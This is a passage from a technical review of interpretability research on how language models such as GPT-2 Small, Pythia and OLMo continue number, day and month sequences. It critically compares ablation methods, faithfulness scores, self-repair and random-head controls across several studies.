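Edits to a lower digit mostly failed. For the numbers 20 to 29, two thirds of these edits produced a number ten too high. Gould and colleagues trace this to a "greater-than bias". A successor head gives higher logits to tokens beyond the successor than to tokens before it, so for "fifth" it favours "eighth" over "second". The outputs "79", "80" and "81" from head 9.1 also fit this bias. The mod-10 features do not have the bias, so the head must get it from some other part of the number's vector, and changing the feature is not enough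 to overcome it.

Days and letters did not respond properly to the edits, although successor heads can increment them. The features also can't fully explain how the heads increment ordinary numbers, because knowing that a number ends in 9 is enough to predict that the next one ends in 0, but not whether it is "20" or "70".

#### Addition in base 10

Later work on a larger model supports the idea of a shared decimal code. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to "February", rather than by counting around a cycle of twelve. When they took the part of the activation that represents the sum in "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they patched in the other direction, from month questions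 that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The features that represent the sum have periods including 2, 5 and 10, so the last digit is again a large part of the code. This model does the calculation in the layer 18 MLP, after the two inputs have reached the last position. In that MLP, 28 neurons (about 0.2%) do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This resembles Lan and colleagues' account of GPT-2 Small, in which heads move the number and MLP 9 increments it. It is not direct evidence for that account, because the question states how much to add and a sequence like "1 2 3" does not.

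### Successor heads in ordinary text

The tests described so far apply the weights of Pythia's head 12.0 to chosen tokens. To see what the head does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and left its effects on later components unchanged. They recorded the cases where this made the correct token less likely, and the "winning" cases, where it lowered that token's logit more than doing the same to any other head.

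Incrementing was the most common role and accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement in prediction that the head provided. For example, the head helped to predict "15" after "low-dose administration of 14- and". It also helped to predict acronyms, such as the "MT" in "Microsoft Test Manager (MT", and numbers higher than an earlier number in the text. Copying contributed a little, though hardly ever in the winning cases. Another 28.7% of the improvement fit none of these categories. The count for incrementing may be slightly too high, because a case qualified if the right token followed any of the five tokens the head attended to most.

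The head's role in acronyms shows that the scores discussed above can miss other things a head does. A successor score, whatever its size, would not indicate that the head also assembles initials.

These results also bear on whether a successor head needs a later MLP. When the researchers instead measured only effects passing through later components, incrementing made up 6.5% of the improvement. They concluded that Pythia's head raises the successor mainly by itself. But the direct and indirect figures are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared directly to judge which effect is larger. Pythia-1.4B is also a different model from GPT-2 Small, whose head 9.1 could still depend on MLP 9.

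For a stricter test, Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered items, such as footnotes or lists marked (A) and (B), where the model had to supply the next label. Head 12.0 ranked first among the attention heads in every passage. This is strong evidence that it is the main head for the task, but an MLP could have contributed more, since the comparison covered only attention heads.

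Elhelo and Geva tested whether Pythia 12B needs its incrementing heads. They ranked the model's heads by how well their OV parts turn a year into the following one, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model answered questions that required the next year. Accuracy fell from 92% to 0%. Removing random heads left it at 87%, and removing the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on other tasks only from 83% to 79%. The model evidently needs heads whose weights can increment a year. But the procedure could remove as many as 150 heads, so it does not show whether one head does most of the incrementing or whether the heads produce an intermediate result that an MLP completes.

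## Removing heads and measuring the loss

Elhelo and Geva ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero, whereas Lan and colleagues replaced outputs in GPT-2 Small with averages over prompts full of random numbers. If a head's output marks tokens as numbers, zeroing removes that signal, but averaging over number-filled prompts may well preserve it. The meaning of a drop in performance therefore depends on what replaced the head's output.

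### What each replacement removes

If $h(x)$ is a head's output on prompt $x$, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ are other prompts, the usual replacements are

$$h_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(x'_n), \qquad h_{\text{resample}} = h(x'_1)$$

Suppose a head writes the sum of two vectors when it attends to a number. One is a mark $m$, which is the same for every number, and the other is a vector $v$ that identifies the number. For a "5", the head writes $m + v_5$. Zero ablation removes both vectors. Mean ablation over random numbers keeps $m$ but replaces $v_5$ with the average of the identity vectors. Resample ablation with a prompt that contains an "8" replaces the output with $m + v_8$, so later components receive the identity of the wrong number.

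| Replacement | Type ("this is a number") | Order | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Mean over random numbers | Kept | Mostly lost | Blurred |
| Mean over other ascending sequences | Kept | Kept | Blurred |
| Output on one random sequence | Kept | Lost | Wrong number |
| Output on one other ascending sequence | Kept | Kept | Wrong number |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to the component that reads it. If later components always receive $m$ at a number, removing it may disrupt parts of the model that have nothing to do with counting. In experiments on extracting small circuits, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that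 zero ablation required more components than mean ablation to maintain performance.

Mean ablation removes only information that varies across the averaged prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example with pairs of code prompts, where the variable name is the same within each pair but differs between pairs. Patching within a pair misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, but averaging over all the pairs removes the name and reveals that part.

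The type of ablation also affects the scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for names and found systematically lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation. The scores also rose with the number of prompts in the average, and they were substantially higher when the researchers computed a percentage for each prompt before averaging.

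### Whether a head is needed and whether a circuit is enough

Removing only one head tests whether that head is necessary, while removing everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a head that moves numbers would be necessary but not sufficient if the model could not count without it but also needed other components to increment the number.

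Many researchers measure sufficiency as faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of a measure such as the logit difference, $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. Lan and colleagues' performance score is $m(C)/m(M)$. The two agree only if the fully ablated model has a logit difference of zero.

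A stricter necessity test removes the whole circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, the model should do no better than with everything ablated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), accuracy was 0.0% after removal for 69 of 75 circuits in Pythia models. Lan and colleagues do not report this test for GPT-2 Small, so the 130 heads outside their numeral circuit might still be able to continue some sequences.

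### The losses in GPT-2 Small

Lan and colleagues removed heads one at a time, both from the finished circuits and from the intact model, by replacing each head's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. The table gives the resulting drops in the performance score, in percentage points.

| Head | Numerals, from circuit | Numerals, from intact model | Number words, from circuit | Number words, from intact model | Months, from circuit | Months, from intact model |
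|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.29 | 4.60 | 78.74 | 91.90 | 52.10 | 29.89 |
| 7.11 | 41.64 | 47.21 | 44.78 | 61.51 | 45.37 | 46.63 |
| 9.1 | 34.94 | 8.78 | 27.74 | 29.93 | 43.03 | 44.01 |
| 4.4 | 33.19 | 13.10 | 34.11 | 52.08 | 73.16 | 54.40 |
| 1.5 | 27.83 | 14.30 | 18.65 | 38.03 | Not in circuit | 13.15 |

Removing head 1.5 from the intact model lowers the months score by 13.15 points, even though the head is not in the months circuit. Pruning can discard such a head because the procedure allows a total loss of up to 20 points.

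The five losses from the numeral circuit add up to about 182 points, more than twice the circuit's original score of 81.01%, so they can't be separate contributions to that score. If each head depends on the one before it, removing any one of them can destroy most of the performance.

Because the heads work in a chain, the size of a loss is also a poor guide to a head's role. In the invented example with Adam, Bob and Claire, removing either the detector or the successor head made the model answer "2" instead of "3". Removing head 0.1 lowers the numeral circuit's performance by almost the same amount as removing head 7.11, but Lan and colleagues give the two heads quite different roles. Removing head 6.10 lowers the three circuits' performance by 14.00, 24.28 and 16.90 points, yet they propose no role for it.

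Comparing the loss across tasks can be more informative than measuring it on one. Head 0.1 seems to detect repeated words, and Lan and colleagues used the same names, items and templates for all three tasks. If the head only detected the repeated wording, removing it should cause about the same loss on each task. But removing it from the intact model causes a loss of 4.60 points on numerals and 91.90 on number words. The intact logit difference might be smaller for number words, which would inflate the percentage, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-fold gap. Either the model can compensate for losing 0.1 on numerals, or the head does something more on number words.

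### Each circuit on the other tasks

To test whether each circuit was sufficient, Lan and colleagues kept one circuit at a time and measured performance on all three tasks. They describe this step as resampling ablation, although they used averages for pruning.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.01% | 48.41% | 113.52% |
| Number words | 87.35% | 81.11% | 103.64% |
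| Months | 43.74% | 32.36% | 80.30% |
| Names (Wang and colleagues) | −6.70% | −15.82% | −9.20% |

The number-word circuit contains 13 of the numeral circuit's 14 heads plus six others, which probably explains why it does better on numerals than the numeral circuit. The numeral circuit reaches less than half of the intact model's performance on number words, so the extra heads matter for number words.

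A score above 100% means that the logit difference favors the right answer more after the ablation than before. Suppose the heads in a circuit contribute 4.5 to the logit difference, while some heads outside it contribute 0.5 and others −1.0. The intact model then has a difference of 4.0. If the values that replace the ablated heads' outputs contribute nothing, keeping only the circuit gives 4.5 / 4.0 = 112.5%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the ablated components include heads that inhibit the right answer on this task but may be useful on others.

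They also write that months score higher with all three sequence circuits than in the intact model, but the months circuit scores only 80.30% on months. The search for that circuit kept removing components as long as the months score stayed at 80% or above, so it ended close to that limit. The search for the numeral circuit didn't use the months score, and the components it kept happened to work well for months.

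The circuit for names is larger than the numeral circuit, with almost twice as many heads (26) and all 12 MLPs. It includes head 0.1 but none of the other four important heads. Even with MLP 9 in this circuit, the model slightly prefers the last member of the sequence to the next one. Size therefore does not explain the numeral circuit's 81.01%, and MLP 9 cannot increment reliably without the right heads before it.

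### The hackathon report's ablations

Mikhail L and colleagues had earlier run a rougher sufficiency test. They kept ten attention heads, chosen by patching on digits, ablated the others, and left all the MLPs intact. The table shows average logit differences, with the percentage of the intact model's value in brackets.

| Heads kept | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.62 | 3.42 | 6.83 |
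| Ten with the largest positive effects | 3.02 (65%) | 3.03 (88%) | 6.03 (88%) |
| Ten with the largest effects of either sign | 2.78 (60%) | 2.90 (85%) | 6.24 (91%) |
| Head 9.1 only | 1.53 (33%) | 2.11 (62%) | 4.15 (61%) |
| Random sets, on average | 0.9 (19%) | 0.1 (3%) | 1.4 (20%) |

Head 9.1 alone preserves more than half of the performance on number words and months. On digits, its score of 1.53 is only about 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the random sets. Using that average as the baseline lowers the faithfulness of the ten-head digit circuit from 65% to 57%.

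Mikhail L and colleagues caution that they would have left this part of their report out of a formal paper. The averages they used kept the order information, and they had too few samples for number words and months. They had not worked out which positions each head writes to, so they left the chosen heads intact at every position. The scores also changed slightly from run to run, and they used only 20 random sets.

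Some of the checks worked. A circuit containing every head reproduced the intact model's scores exactly, and the ten-head circuit scored low on Wang and colleagues' sentences about names, so it does not do well on just any prompt.

They repeated the test with averages from the same prompts they were scoring, and the ten heads reached 108% on months and 102% on days of the week. They regarded these results as inflated. With so few prompts, each prompt contributes a noticeable share of the average that replaces its own activations. They concluded that, even with the inflated results, they had not found a circuit that came close to the full model.

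### What the loss of head 1.5 measures

Lan and colleagues call head 1.5 a detector of similar members, but the 27.83-point loss from removing it need not come from losing a "number" mark. An average over random numerals preserves any mark shared by all numerals.

The loss could instead come from information that averaging removes or weakens. When head 1.5 attends from the "4" to the "3", it may write something specific to the "3". The mark could also vary in strength, as in the invented example, where it was stronger at the second number because the detector had more numbers to attend to. If numerals attend more to close neighbours than to distant ones, ordered sequences would receive stronger marks than random ones, and averaging would weaken those stronger marks. These possibilities follow from the design, and no published measurement distinguishes between them.

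Repeating the ablation with other averages would help show what information the head supplies. If the loss disappears when the average comes from other ascending sequences, the head was supplying order. If the loss remains, the identity of the numbers is the more likely cause. Averaging over sentences with ordinary words in place of the numerals would also remove the information that a token is a number, so any additional loss would be a rough estimate of how much that information contributes.

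### Counting in DistilGPT2

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) compared random and ascending replacements in a smaller relative of GPT-2 with six layers and 72 heads. The model had to continue sequences of 30 consecutive numbers, such as "147 148 149", and the intact model was right 99.8% of the time.

In the main experiment, Teplica replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on another ascending sequence, such as one containing "325 326 327". With six heads (2.6, 2.7, 2.11, 3.10, 4.1 and 4.9) and all the MLPs left intact, accuracy was still 86%. But the replacement outputs of the other 66 heads still carried the information that the numbers were rising by one. The six heads are therefore nearly enough to increment a number once the model has recognised the sequence, but the result doesn't show that they can recognise it.

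Teplica originally used random numbers as the replacement, and head 2.4 appeared very important. The head had almost no effect when the replacement was another ascending sequence. One would expect this pattern from a head that supplies order information.

The attention pattern of head 2.4 is consistent with this. From each number, the head attends to the number one lower, and less strongly to the numbers lower by 11, 21 and so on. The pattern holds even when the numbers are shuffled or separated by other text, so it depends on their values rather than their positions. This makes it more plausible, though not certain, that head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small also matches pairs of numbers regardless of position. Teplica gives no accuracy figure for removing head 2.4, and the study was one person's summer project.

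Removing single neurons gave results that resemble the mod-10 features in Pythia. About a third of the most important 0.5% of neurons responded mainly to the last digit. When Teplica removed one neuron in layer 4, whose activity repeats every five numbers, the probability of the right token fell by several percentage points.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The loss from removing a head can understate what the head does, because later components may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

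*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing the drop in a head's direct contribution with the drop in the final logit. For example, if the direct contribution falls by 2.0 but the logit by only 0.8, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.2. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many of the later heads in Pythia-1B showed imperfect self-repair.

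The best-studied case is the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small. Head 10.6 attends to the correct name even in the intact model, with an average weight of 0.29, but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that its contribution tripled to 0.21 after the main Name Movers were removed.

Self-repair can happen without a spare copy of the lost head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in this circuit to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logit of a name they attend to. When the Name Movers are missing, these two heads attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less. Backup heads instead attend more to the name and raise its logit.

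Lan and colleagues see possible backups in their results. Removing heads 0.1, 4.4 and 9.1 causes a far larger loss in the numeral circuit than in the intact model, as it would if pruning had already removed their replacements. The losses also fit the reverse explanation, which Lan and colleagues mention, that these heads are themselves backups and matter only when other parts are missing. Measuring the direct contribution of 9.1 before and after removing other heads, as in the study of 10.6, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Head 7.11 shows no such sign of a backup, since removing it causes a larger loss in the intact model than in the circuit on all three tasks.

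The loss for a head thus depends on what is already missing, and a different order of removal could change it.

Teplica tested redundancy by removing heads in pairs. For heads $A$ and $B$, one can compute

$$\text{loss}(A, B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

A positive result means that each head can partly make up for the loss of the other. In the earlier four-head example, removing the two detectors separately loses 10 and 5 points, but removing both loses 63, so the result is 48. A negative result suggests that the heads form a chain, where removing both is hardly worse than removing one. The result was close to zero for most pairs of the six heads in DistilGPT2, which suggests little redundancy among them, but the test would not have detected backups outside the set. Lan and colleagues do not report results for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small.

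### Predicting the next day in GPT-2 Small

In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues removed heads while the model completed sentences such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They compared setting a head's output to zero with replacing it by one of two averages, each taken over 256 sentences. The first average used sentences such as "If today is house, tomorrow is", which remove only the day. The second used sentences such as "If dog is tree, her is", which also remove most of the context.

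Removing head 10.3 increased the loss most with both averages. This head attends to today's name with a weight of 0.71 and copies it. Head 9.1, which increments the day, was the only head that ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt, but removing it increased the loss less. Ranking heads by loss would therefore not have identified the incrementing head. The sequence circuits of Lan and colleagues do not contain 10.3.

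With zero ablation, heads 0.8 and 11.0 seemed as important as 10.3, and the contributions of three helpful heads in layer 8 became less clear. Removing head 8.9 or 10.7 improved the predictions, although 8.9 belongs to the numeral circuit and 10.7 to the months circuit. A head that hinders one task can evidently help with a similar one.

In the sufficiency tests, the researchers kept only heads 9.1 and 10.3 and replaced the other heads with averages. The two heads produced almost the same top tokens as they had in the intact model, but the model's answers were poor because the averages added unhelpful content to the residual stream that outweighed the two heads' output. Keeping heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8 as well helped. A circuit can therefore fail a sufficiency test even though its heads still work, because the replacements interfere.

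They then bypassed the rest of the network by passing the tokens through MLP 0, feeding the result to heads 9.1 and 10.3, and adding MLP 9, while forcing both heads to attend only to the day. This setup gave the right answer on all seven prompts, and on 11 of 12 prompts about months. A simpler version was right for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, on a prompt where the intact model did badly.

These results are good evidence that 9.1 can increment with little help, but they do not test detection, because the experimenters chose which token the head attended to. When its attention was not fixed, 9.1 gave the day only 0.21 of its attention, and forcing it to attend fully to the day improved the predictions of the otherwise intact model.

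Their account of MLP 9 also differs from that of Lan and colleagues. They compared the logits of the seven days of the week before and after this MLP, and concluded that it mainly lowers the logit of *today*, which the copying heads have raised too far. The losses from removing MLP 9 on number sequences fit both accounts, because lowering the logit of the last member increases the logit difference just as raising that of the next one does.

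### Random and shuffled controls

Removing any head may do some harm, so a measured loss is more informative when compared with the loss from removing random heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each head of GPT-2 Small on a task where the model repeats four words. Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most harm on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. On average, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, which makes the word about a third less likely. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. In 1,000 draws of each kind, no random set did as much damage as the chosen five.

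The heads may not be specific to copying. After Huang subtracted the damage the same removals did to addition, there was only weak evidence that removing these heads hurt copying more than removing random ones (*p* = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (*p* = 0.274). One of the five heads, 11.0, also stood out when Gould, Ho and colleagues used zero ablation on days of the week. It did not stand out when they used averages instead of zeros, so zeroing it may disrupt the model in general.

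Huang also found a programming error that controls might not catch. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before returning them, so setting part of the returned vector to zero removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the incorrect and correct lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

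Random controls matter most when an experiment removes many heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a large random set from the same layers as the heads under study destroyed 97.1% of the measured behaviour in GPT-Neo. In GPT-2 Small, Lan and colleagues isolated the numeral circuit by removing 130 of 144 heads, and they compared it only with the circuit for names. They did use random sets in Llama-2-7B. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* applies controls from the same layers to successor heads in newer models.

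Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied prompts whose examples follow an abstract pattern, such as a third word that repeats the first. Wessel took the outputs of a few heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with one. In a shuffled control, the two prompts followed the same rule but used different words. Accuracy in Llama 3.1-8B rose to 83% with or without shared words, so these heads carried the rule rather than particular words. In Gemma 2-2B, the insertion had only 69% as much effect when the words differed.

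The equivalent test for the number heads would be to take a head's output from "6 7 8 9", insert it into a run on random numbers, and check whether the model becomes more likely to continue upwards from the last of those numbers. An order detector should pass this test with any ascending sequence. A mover would instead push the model towards "9", and a successor head towards "10".

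## Repeating the tests in other models

Heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 all belong to one small network, so the way they divide the work could be an accident of its training. Lan and colleagues repeated their search in Llama-2-7B and found two heads that resemble 4.4 and 9.1. A later study of three other models selected heads only by whether they had the expected attention pattern, and these were often not the heads the models needed.

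### Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues pruned the model on bare sequences of the numerals 1 to 9, number words or months. One backward sweep left circuits of 80 to 100 components. Three heads stood out, and the table shows how many percentage points the performance score fell when the researchers removed each one from the circuit.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
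| 5.25 | 29.24 | 21.32 | 12.87 | Detects ordered members, like 4.4 |
| 16.0 | 27.02 | 14.18 | 13.74 | Unclear |
| 20.17 | 56.78 | 40.03 | 27.26 | Successor head, like 9.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues lowered their threshold for an important head from 20 points to 12. Head 16.0 averages 18.3 points, so it would have missed the original threshold.

In head 5.25, sequence members attend to one another when they are in order, but not when they are out of order. The pattern is similar for sequences that rise by more than one. Head 4.4 might simply match each number with the number one below it. A head that did only this would not show the pattern on "2 4 6", so 5.25 probably responds to something broader than consecutive numbers.

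Head 20.17 attends from the last position only to the most recent member. Its successor score is 33.3%, compared with an average of 0.46% for the model's heads. This score is far lower than head 9.1's but stands out more from the average. The evidence for head 16.0 is much weaker. Later tokens in the prompt seem to attend to the full stop that ends the first sentence, and Lan and colleagues see only a slight resemblance to head 7.11.

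The losses were measured on bare sequences, but the attention patterns come from prompts with other words between the sequence members, so it is uncertain whether the heads behave the same way in both. In this model, Lan and colleagues pruned only components, not connections, so they did not test whether head 5.25 passes anything to head 20.17.

They did compare their circuits with random heads, this time setting outputs to zero. Removing the 86 heads of the numeral circuit made the model fail on 96% of sequences that rise by one, compared with 3% for random sets of 100 heads. On double-digit addition, the figures were 98% and 32.8%. The random heads did not come from the same layers as the circuit's heads, which may explain part of the gap.

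Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 did less damage. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, the model failed on 37.2% of those it had previously answered correctly, compared with 12.6% when three random heads were removed. In that example, it answered "November" instead of "May". Plain sequences such as "1 2 3" were harder to disrupt, and most prompts failed only after about 40 to 80 heads were removed. The 57-point loss for head 20.17 therefore applies to a pruned circuit, and the intact model seems to have other ways to continue a sequence.

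### Selecting heads by attention in three newer models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a June 2026 preprint by Yongzhong Xu, tests whether the same attention patterns matter in different models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B shares OLMo's training data but is a mixture-of-experts model, with 64 alternative MLPs, or experts, in each layer, and it uses eight of them for each token.

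To test sequence continuation, Xu used 118 bare five-member sequences drawn from days, months, ordinals such as "third", and the numbers 1 to 99. The total is consistent with 94 number sequences and 24 others, so the results mainly concern numbers. The models gave the right next member for 76% to 81% of the sequences.

A bare sequence ends in the member to increment, so a successor head at the last position should attend to its own position. Xu ranked all heads by how strongly they did this relative to their attention elsewhere, then removed the top five together and measured the drop in accuracy. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of five other heads, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the top five.

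Xu describes the ablation as replacing each head's output with its average over the test prompts. All of these prompts are in order, so the experiment could easily miss an order detector. The preprint also says that it follows the procedure in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), but that paper describes setting the outputs to zero, so there is some doubt about which method was used.

### Results on sequences

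The table gives losses in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten random sets.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Selected heads | 3.5, 2.1, 8.5, 1.4, 7.0 | 0.2, 0.10, 0.1, 0.0, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.14, 10.5, 7.10, 1.4 |
| Loss from removing them | 38.1 | 80.5 | 1.7 |
| Average loss from random heads | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

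The 38-point loss in Pythia is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average loss from random sets of heads, and at least one random set caused a 73-point loss. Xu first ran a single random set, which caused a 3.4-point loss and made the selected heads look 11 times as harmful as random ones. With ten random sets, the ratio fell to 1.8.

In OLMo, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy to zero. This drop was 1.4 times the average for the random sets, and no set of heads could have exceeded that ratio because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Accuracy is therefore too coarse a measure for this comparison. Reporting the logit of the right answer for all ten random sets would show whether removing the selected heads did more damage than accuracy can measure.

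Xu attributes the high random losses to layer 0, where heads do early processing that the rest of the model depends on. This fits OLMo, whose five selected heads are all in that layer, but it can't explain the wide spread in Pythia, which has no selected heads there. Some of Pythia's random sets probably included an important head from another layer.

In OLMoE, by contrast, removing the five selected heads had little effect, but removing the previous-token heads caused a drop of 57.6 points. Removing the previous-token heads in Pythia caused a drop of 28.0 points. Xu says that the OLMoE result has a clean random control, although the table of ten-set controls does not include it.

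In "3 4 5 6 7", a previous-token head attends from the "7" to the "6", and it could again be either copying the number or checking the order. An experiment on names in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) could help determine which. It replaces only the value vector at the attended position, which changes what a head copies from there but leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the head's output follows the replacement, the head carries the name itself; otherwise, it may only track repetition. In OLMoE, one could replace the value vector of the "6" with that of a "2", or with that of a "6" from a sequence that is out of order. The first replacement should have an effect if the heads carry the number, and the second if they carry information about order.

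### Greater-than and shrinking margins

Xu also tested prompts such as one saying that something "lasted from the year 1432 to the year 14", where the model has to complete the second year with a number above 32. This task comes from earlier work on GPT-2 Small. All three models were right on 99.6% of the 500 prompts. This time Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the last position to the last two digits of the first year.

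In Pythia, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 68.6 points, while removing any of the ten random sets had essentially no effect. This is the clearest result in the study. Two of the five selected heads, 8.5 and 7.0, were also on Pythia's list for sequences, so these two may contribute to both tasks.

In OLMo, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the top answer was still almost always a valid year. However, the margin, defined here as the average logit of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, fell by 1.98 from about 5.0.

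The same thing happened in OLMoE on the two-name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. Xu removed heads that attend from the last position to the repeated name, as S-Inhibition Heads do. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. For a single test sentence with those logit differences, the right name would go from 52 times as likely as the wrong one to 2.6 times as likely. Xu concludes that accuracy should not be the main measure in ablation studies.

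This conclusion weakens another of Xu's claims, that the previous-token heads are the main cause in OLMoE. Removing the eight previous-token heads lowered greater-than accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the five selected heads. But removing the selected heads reduced the margin slightly more (2.33 against 2.21), even though there were fewer of them.

### Five outcomes of an ablation

The study covers four tasks in three models, including the names task and a task about which person lives in which city. Xu found that heads with plausible attention patterns could have quite different effects, and sorted the results into five outcomes.

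| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of the sets tested, and at least 3 times the random effect | Greater-than in Pythia: −69 points, random 0 |
| Secondary cause | Usually a loss of at least 10 points and 3 times the random effect, but another set matters more | Names in Pythia: S-Inhibition candidates −33, random −4, previous-token heads −82 |
| Correlate | Expected attention pattern, but little or no loss | Names in Pythia: Name Mover candidates +7 |
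| Interferer | Removal improves performance | Cities in Pythia: selected heads +37 |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the random effect, or at most twice as large | Sequences in OLMoE: −2, random −21 |

By these criteria, the heads selected for sequences in Pythia and OLMo are not primary causes, because their effects are only 1.8 and 1.4 times the random effect. Xu's summary still lists them as the main heads for the task and notes that OLMo's are in layer 0. OLMo's ratio is weak evidence either way, because the random losses were too large to allow a much higher one.

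The interferers were identified using prompts of the form "A lives in X. B lives in Y. A lives in". Removing the five selected heads from Pythia raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, as do about half of all heads in the model. When Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where heads that attend mainly to the first token seem to perform much of the computation.

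Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time to separate those that help from those that interfere, and suggests that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. An experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is a counterexample. Removing four heads together from a small model lowered its accuracy at recalling a codeword from 84.3% to 15.1%, a loss of 69 points. The four individual losses add up to only 37 points. Removing one of the heads alone lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which would probably have counted as a null result.

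The "correlate" label has a similar weakness. In Pythia, removing the Name Mover candidates raised accuracy on the names task by 7 points, and removing the S-Inhibition candidates lowered it by 33. Removing both sets lowered it by 53 points, and the model then slightly favored the wrong name. The Name Mover candidates evidently matter once the S-Inhibition candidates are removed, so they may be backups.

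### Whether the selected heads are successor heads

A successor head is defined by what its OV part writes, but Xu selected the 15 candidate heads only by where they attend. A head can attend to its own position and write something unrelated to the next number. The preprint does not report successor scores for the candidates, so it does not establish that any of them increments numbers.

Pythia's top candidate, head 3.5, is especially doubtful. It puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on its own position. It made the list because it attends to almost nothing else, which inflates its score relative to the remaining tokens. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* had already identified it as a previous-token head. The 38-point loss from the "successor" set and the 28-point loss from the previous-token set may therefore both include the effect of removing this head.

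Seven of the 15 candidates are in layer 0. The test by Gould and colleagues feeds the first MLP's output to the head, but layer 0 heads run before that MLP, so they can't play the role the test describes. OLMo's head 0.2 places 98% of its attention on the current token, so it mostly reads that token's initial vector and writes a transformed version back to the same position. This could be a general step in processing any token, in which case removing the head would damage many tasks besides counting.

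The ranking could also miss real successor heads. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small, which put only about a fifth of its attention on the day being incremented, would rank below a head with 98% self-attention. Pythia 1B may well contain a successor head, since all the Pythia models of this size or larger that Gould and colleagues tested did well on Roman numerals. The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B is in layer 12, whereas Xu's candidates in Pythia 1B are all in layers 1 to 8.

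The "successor-like" attention in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* is a different pattern, which runs from a character to the separator just before it.

Attention is still useful evidence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds a significant but noisy correlation between attention and the results of causal tests for heads that copy text. For a task as specific as incrementing, attention is best used to choose which heads to test further.

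The study shows that strong self-attention at the last number is not enough to identify the heads a model needs to continue a sequence, but not that these models lack successor heads or can count without them. To test that, one could compute a successor score for every head in the three models, remove the highest-scoring heads, and compare the losses with those from removing random heads in the same layers. Comparing results on bare sequences and sentence prompts would also show whether the high-scoring heads matter more when the model has to move the number to a different position.

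### Model families and training runs

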